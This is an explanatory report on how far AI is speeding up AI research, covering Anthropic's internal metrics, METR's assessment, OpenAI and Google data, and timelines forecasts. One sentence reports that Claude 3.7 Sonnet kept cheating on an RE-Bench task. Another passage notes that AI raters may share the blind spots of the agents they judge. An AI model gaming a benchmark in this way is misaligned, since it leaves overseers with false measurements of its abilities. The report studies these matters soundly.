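research speedup = labour uplift^0.55 × growth in compute^0.45

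With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5. So two people who agree on how much AI helps researchers could still disagree about whether it has doubled the pace of research, if one is thinking of uplift and the other of research speed.

The speed of research can also rise for reasons other than AI. If a lab had eight times the compute after two years, the formula would give a 2.5-fold speedup from that alone. An uplift of 3.5 from AI would double this to 5.1-fold. Attributing the whole speedup to AI would overstate its contribution by a factor of 2.5.

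A single doubling of research output would speed up progress for a time, but the effect would fade unless AI kept getting more useful. Improvements get harder to find, so labs have needed rapidly growing inputs just to keep progress steady.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how quickly AI's usefulness would have to grow for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so raising effort by a given percentage raises efficiency by about the same percentage. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the process to continue without more people or chips, those 6.5 points would have to multiply research effort by 2.7, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

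Cunningham and colleagues then assume that Claude made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff reported. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit was close to zero, and Claude Opus 4.8, which implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point. They think even this estimate is very likely too high. The estimate also treats labour uplift as growth in total research effort. Applying Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would reduce it to about 5% per point.

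By these figures, AI was well short of sustaining its own acceleration. But 9% is an average since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each extra point has been rising. They also caution that the 15% threshold depends on uncertain data and a simplified model.

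## What has been measured inside the labs

The fourfold productivity gain in that last estimate comes from a March 2026 poll. Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspected the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. Redwood Research wanted to know what the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

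An earlier staff survey had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

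Labs also count how much code their agents write and how many research tasks the agents finish. Neither count shows whether better models arrive sooner, because that requires measuring the models themselves.

### Code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The company's leaders have put the current share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

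The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa's central estimate, from the same count, was an uplift of only about 2.5 times.

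Engineers would have merged only an eighth of this code at the old rate, so Claude's 80% share of it doesn't mean that Claude has taken over 80% of the work people used to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in an API, an interface between programs, by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were incremental work on a large scale, but Anthropic cites them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so they didn't save anyone four years. Reducing errors of this kind also doesn't make the next model more capable.

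Code quality seems to have held up. Anthropic's staff don't all agree, but many thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. Claude has also improved at tasks without a clear specification. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it rose 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged whether these sessions succeeded, and some of the rise could be due to changes in the kinds of tasks staff gave it.

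Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and that its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. An October 2026 study of employment at Anthropic also pointed to human attention as a bottleneck. Automated review may help somewhat. Anthropic ran a Claude reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Deciding which ideas to pursue is harder to automate, because it requires the kind of judgement that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations.

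### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs track how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the labs divide their compute. The first measure, the R&D Automation Index, is meant to cover research as well as code.

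The index grades how far AI has taken over different parts of the work. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes a shift from AI that "collaborates" with people to AI that "leads", making more consequential decisions such as the direction of research. In the September results, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

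These results describe who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If the 26% is also a share of staff time, that work now takes people no time, and everything else takes as long as before, then by Amdahl's law research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise work that Claude leads, or larger, because Claude speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead.

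The percentage also depends on how the index weights different kinds of work. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude leads one of four kinds of work, and that this kind takes up a tenth of staff hours. The index would be 25% if it weighted each kind equally and 10% if it weighted them by hours. Neither figure would measure how much of the lab's progress came from that work.

Claude made most of the ratings. This lets Anthropic rate far more work than people could read, but a Claude rater may share the blind spots of the Claude agent it is judging. For example, it might accept the agent's own account of who made a decision.

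Anthropic also checked whether the Claude judge in its separate next-step test favoured the models. It repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been a strong one, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This provides some reassurance, since the judge evidently doesn't always side with Claude models. But it could see how each session had turned out, whereas a rater deciding who led a project has no outcome to check against.

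Rater bias alone is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but the underlying change could have been more gradual than that. If Claude's role in many projects grew slowly at about the same time, a lot of work could move from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations, who would monitor measures like this one with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

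### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already begun a similar exercise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its team at the company amounted to about two and a half full-time posts and stayed for just over eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to a list quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

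Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

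The published evidence is mainly about Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR estimated that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which could make the comparison with other developers misleading.

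Including unreleased models also helped raise the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models make that hard to believe.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A lab can speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

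Suppose Anthropic is now progressing at exactly twice its old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would have reached 1.2 times the old rate without it, and AI multiplied that rate by about 1.67. By Greenblatt's rough formula, with compute fixed, that speedup would require a labour uplift of about 2.5.

This matches Kwa's central estimate from the code count, but that may well be a coincidence. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and Kwa used code from the spring, while METR's data run into the autumn. METR's baseline period also included some help from AI, so the calculation leaves out AI's contribution before October 2025.

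Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic told METR the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was free to make. That may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to read it.

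METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public can therefore see METR's judgement on the question Davidson and Epoch AI disagree on, but not the data that might help settle it.

### What well-specified tasks leave open

AECI is built from benchmark scores, so it mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes it is unclear how well METR's finding applies to more complicated real work.

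AI might speed up progress on such tasks more than progress in general, because easily checked work suits both training and the agents' own research. Agents that speed up a lab's research are therefore likely to speed up the kind of progress the index measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the abilities a lab cares about are easy to check and improve at twice the old rate, while the other half improve at the old rate. The index would show progress at twice the old rate, but the average across all the abilities would be 1.5 times the old rate.

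The half the index misses could also matter more for automating the rest of the lab. If models mainly get better at work they already do well, they will finish that work sooner but won't take over many new kinds of work. Claude's rising success on open-ended tasks at Anthropic is evidence against such a sharp split, though Anthropic hasn't shown whether that improvement has accelerated too.

Pretraining loss can be measured without a set of tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his lab's loss trend since GPT-3.5 in November 2026, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's in reply. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because labs can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

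However, the loss does not reflect post-training. If agents had greatly improved only post-training, a lab's loss curve would show no acceleration. Kaplan also sees three drawbacks to Pachocki's proposal to use loss as the basis for a limit on AI development.

### The August risk report

Before METR finished, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read a private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

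METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators showed a 1.97-fold acceleration in research. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two". Both are accurate, but a reader of the public report could have supposed that the acceleration was 1.3-fold.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, and the company's benchmark for this is a doubling of the pace. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said in a comment Mowshowitz quotes that, from her reading of the November assessment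 and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public estimates of AI's overall effect on research and development rose over the year. The Mythos system card put it "well short of" a factor of two, as Kwa notes. By late September, the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. METR's figure surprised some people who had followed these developments, and several forecasters shortened their timelines.

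### OpenAI's figures by kind of work

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about which research tasks its agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to speed up by less than either increase, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale up a system.

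By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they do, and that OpenAI counted some research support staff as researchers. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

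OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, separates research inputs, such as agent spending and staff time, from outputs, such as experiments and scores on the capabilities index. It also shows that the agents' performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

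Watching over training runs and writing efficient inference code are both routine work that a lab might hope to automate first, but the agents were good at the former and failed at the latter. How incremental a job is, then, is a poor guide to whether agents can do it. The result is also surprising because starter-code optimization tasks leave out the labour-intensive work of watching over training runs, while writing efficient inference code sounds much closer to what they measure. The agents may have failed at inference code because production code has to fit into a large shared system, whereas a speedrun script stands alone.

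Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the internal data from OpenAI and Google to compare real work with benchmarks. He estimated the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. His central estimates for internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure was 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

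An agent can have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and still finish nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours if its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Naam also compares real requests with tasks that test designers have checked. Critics objected that some of the real requests may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Even if the true gap is several times smaller than Naam's, scores on well-specified tasks would greatly overstate how reliably agents handle ordinary lab work.

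### Models that help train models

OpenAI disclosed a more direct use of AI in July 2026, when it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model. In spring 2026, the best agents on PostTrainBench, which simulates this stage of development, had scored only about half as much as the developers' own versions. The disclosure shows that a lab found an agent useful for real post-training work, but not that the agent could have done the job alone or how much sooner the smaller model was ready because of it.

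Google has reported much less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. These findings are consistent if the automated components are a small part of the whole, like the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up.

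Google may really be getting less out of its agents than Anthropic, or it may require a bigger effect before calling it significant. Naam wants Anthropic to publish task data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would at least let outsiders compare how agents perform at the three companies.

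## How forecasts use success on these tasks

Data on real work inside the labs is recent and incomplete, so until 2026 forecasters of automated AI research relied mostly on public benchmarks. Starter-code optimization tasks were an obvious choice because they look like lab work and come with scores from human experts. But forecasters still have to judge how far success on such a task is from doing a researcher's job.

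### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the scenario's dates. It predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human research engineer using 5% of its computing budget. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run.

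Benchmarks and gaps, one of the two methods, starts with a prediction of when AI will saturate RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average of 1.5 on METR's normalized scale, roughly what they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. They left out two of the seven environments because a lucky guess could win the scaling law task and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on the restricted architecture task. The best agents at the time scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 during 2026.

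They didn't think an agent with this score would be a superhuman coder. They expected it to need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour jobs. So they listed what it would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each gap. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives everyone's median, in months.

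| Gap | What the AI must do to close it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer projects | Complete clearly specified, month-long projects 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | Do this in files totalling more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
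| Specialization | Work on the exact projects AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Work 30 times as fast, with 30 copies per engineer | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Close gaps nobody has thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only rough, because the actual forecast drew each gap at random from a wide range and allowed for AI speeding up progress. For example, if progress averaged 1.5 times the 2024 pace, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress at that pace would take about 28 months.

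This method gave a median date of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same forecast for RE-Bench, so the four-year gap between their medians comes from what they expected to happen afterwards. They disagreed most about missing feedback, which FutureSearch thought would take three times as long to overcome as Lifland did.

There was little evidence to base that estimate on. In METR's original experiments, agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for the human experts, so they relied on the score more. To estimate the effect of losing the score, Lifland first guessed that agents would be set back 1 to 18 months if they couldn't make many attempts and keep the best. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because very vague work is harder still, and then assumed that earlier progress would already have closed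 50% to 90% of the gap. The result ranged from 0.8 to 45 months.

### How the forecast has fared

The date for RE-Bench looks about right. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed 97% of its RE-Bench runs. Passing a run isn't the same as averaging 1.5, so this doesn't confirm the exact date, but the benchmark was close to exhausted at the time projected from the curve. Forecasters have also done fairly well on some other benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the forecasters' median prediction for the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2025 was 88%, and the actual score was 81%.

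The gaps are harder to check, but the first, which concerned long projects with clear instructions and tests, may be closing faster than expected. Greenblatt gave his agents projects of this kind. He wrote in his Redwood Research post that he had expected agents to handle jobs about 4 times longer when the work was easy to check, not 20 times longer. He estimated a 50% success rate on some month-long jobs, which is below the 80% in the table. But that came within weeks of Opus 4.6's release, when Lifland and Jurkovic would have expected more than a year of further work. The feedback gap looks harder to close, judging by how agents handled research questions without a score in the shadow evaluations.

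The largest known errors in the forecast were in parts of the model unrelated to RE-Bench. In May 2025 Lifland improved how the model handled diminishing returns to research and made several smaller changes, which moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030. In December the team disclosed a coding mistake that had overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, the program used a speedup of 3.06 instead of 1.87. The mistake had changed the median by about nine months.

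### From benchmarks to uplift

The AI Futures Project replaced this model at the end of 2025. The new model predicted an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. RE-Bench is a small part of the task set used to measure time horizon, so starter-code tasks still affected the forecast, but much less than before.

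By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new data showed time horizons growing faster than they had thought. But the forecast also depended on Kokotajlo's own judgment of the horizon an automated coder would need, which he had cut from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

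Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this a huge weakness and doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, by estimating how long uplift minus 1 takes to double. If engineers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, the next doublings bring them to 2, 3 and 5 times. This avoids the question of how a benchmark relates to real work, as long as somebody can measure the uplift properly. That is one reason for the renewed interest in using starter-code tasks for experiments on people, such as METR's pilot comparing researchers using two models.

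### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later, and the group changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Once it arrived, a company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

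They combined several methods:

| What the method extends or assumes | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent growth of AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The labour uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The levels of automation Anthropic reports for its own work | Late 2027 |
| The extra uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
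| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software progress can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Their own earlier model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods starts from RE-Bench or anything like it, but well-specified tasks still matter because METR measured Anthropic's acceleration mainly with an index built from benchmark scores. A forecaster now has to ask whether faster improvement on benchmarks means faster improvement at research, instead of how far a good score is from a researcher's job.

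The agreement between the dates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment was their biggest influence, and the automation levels come from Anthropic too. If Anthropic's position is unusual, or its figures are misleading, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

### How a doubled pace becomes 1.7

METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Two natural ways of separating out AI's part give nearly the same answer.

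Splitting a doubling of speed on a logarithmic scale, with 80% credited to AI, gives AI a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Splitting the added speed in the same proportions gives AI a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. AI's factor rounds to 1.7 either way.

The uncertainty about the total matters much more than the choice of method. With the same 80% share, the logarithmic method turns METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4.

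The 1.7 figure shocked the group. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. The figure also put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

A speedup of 1.7 was very unlikely under the model but seems to have happened, so either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model, but couldn't decide which part of it had failed. Their February 2027 date is hard to trust because it comes from the few simulations that reached 1.7 in a model they already thought was faulty. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

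### What the other forecasts depend on

In May 2026, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI development with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. He expected somebody to demonstrate, within a year or two, a model training its own successor. He thought this would probably be done with a smaller model, because frontier models cost far more and depend on many very capable people.

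He bases his date on many benchmarks improving together rather than on a formula, and he accepts that every benchmark has flaws. Besides the training-speed task, he cites CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to reproduce published papers' results from their code, and MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions. The top score on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months, and the top score on MLE-Bench rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. To get from these scores to a successor model, he has to assume that the field advances mainly through engineering.

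Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also discuss what would happen after full automation, which depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvements expands the automated workforce by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next round, so progress accelerates. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

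A forecaster can expect automation soon without expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven progress keeps accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Davidson says METR's findings strongly shortened his timelines but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion. He thinks a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strictest views of how much compute limits progress. A shortage of chips could still slow progress later.

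Karthik Tadepalli doubts that the doubling came mostly from labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR didn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. A lab whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

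Tadepalli also tests the uplift that Anthropic's staff have reported, which reached 12 times in informal polls in October. By Greenblatt's formula, even an uplift of 7 times would strangely imply that the company would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3 times.

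The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the answer leaves out everything it contributed. But METR was also measuring a recent change, from a baseline that ended in October 2025, and for that purpose GPT-5.2 is a more relevant comparison than no AI. The OpenAI result is therefore a serious challenge to the higher figures, though the two companies may differ.

Other forecasts take the acceleration at face value. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

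### Researchers inside and outside the labs

Researchers were divided along similar lines before any of this evidence appeared. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

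Seventeen of them expected AI to become very good at coding first and then gradually take over research. Most of the frontier lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to this through incremental improvements, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. But a professor gave one of the plainest statements of the optimistic view, describing automated research as a "humongous search" through the settings that affect a model, which is close to what an agent does in a starter-code optimization task.

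In 15 interviews, people distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, since AI can easily produce many ideas. A PhD student argued that a few ideas account for most of the value, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than the exceptions. On this view, an agent could keep improving at optimization for years without becoming a good researcher.

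A frontier lab researcher objected to the idea that AI self-improvement is absent today and will suddenly start working. He expected a "much more gradual" change, with neither a barrier nor an explosion. If he is right, AI would take over one task after another, and its effect would look like a growing supply of labour. There may then be no single date to forecast.

Lab staff know more than academics about what frontier work involves, so their confidence is some evidence that they are right. But they also work for companies that profit from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. Academics have less to gain from predicting it, but several told the interviewers that their colleagues rarely think about the question. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited partly through personal contacts, so the interviews are better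 evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

### Why more evidence may not settle it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought some of these people together in July 2025 at a workshop that included staff from frontier companies, academics, forecasters and government officials. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong opinions fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, and the other slower progress that levels off much earlier.

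Both groups could accept the same facts and still disagree. One participant from a frontier company had used AI to create about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. People who think research is mostly work of this kind will see AI helping to build its successor, while people who think the hard part is knowing which environments are worth having will see a very good tool. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each side interprets it using its own assumptions about how research works.

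The reaction to METR's assessment partly supports this. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been too slow, while Tadepalli, after first largely endorsing the findings, looked for causes other than AI. But people did change their minds, and more specific data could change them further. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies record how researchers divide their time, how compute is used and how spending is split between people and machines. Figures on experiment compute would be directly relevant to Tadepalli's objection.

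### Changing one premise at a time

**The share of incremental work.** If small improvements contribute less to progress than Clark believes, a superhuman coder would accelerate progress less. Its arrival date would hardly change, because that depends on what AI can do with code. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5. If researchers spent half their time on thinking that the coder couldn't do or replace, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to twofold. Lifland and Jurkovic's figures are much higher partly because they expected the first such system to also have at least average research taste. Clark's date would also be later, unless AI learned to supply the ideas, while a larger share of incremental work would make it earlier.

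Every forecast moves later if the tests are a worse match for real lab work. In the 2025 method, replacing Lifland's estimate for missing feedback with FutureSearch's adds about 12 months at the 2024 pace. In forecasts based on time horizons, the delay depends on how fast the horizons grow. If they double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, Greenblatt's 40- to 60-fold gap between easily checked work and typical company tasks amounts to a lag of nearly two years. That lag could stay the same as agents improve, in which case the mismatch would delay automation but not prevent it.

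The November forecasts also depend on how well benchmarks represent real work. If the abilities that benchmarks miss are improving more slowly, and overall progress is therefore 1.5 times its old pace rather than twice, an 80% share for AI gives a speedup of about 1.4 instead of 1.7. Evidence that agents do as well on messy work as on benchmarks would move the forecast dates earlier.

The premise about judgement has the largest effect on the forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher, since that milestone requires AI to replace people entirely. The straight-line forecast for 2027 assumes that research taste will keep improving at its recent pace. In TasteVal, models' final performance has lately improved much more slowly than their efficiency, and neither measures how well they choose problems. A forecaster who thinks the slower trend is the better guide should expect this milestone later,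 perhaps by years.

The forecast date for an automated coder would stay about the same. Much of the acceleration would also remain if people can supply the missing judgement without checking every result themselves.
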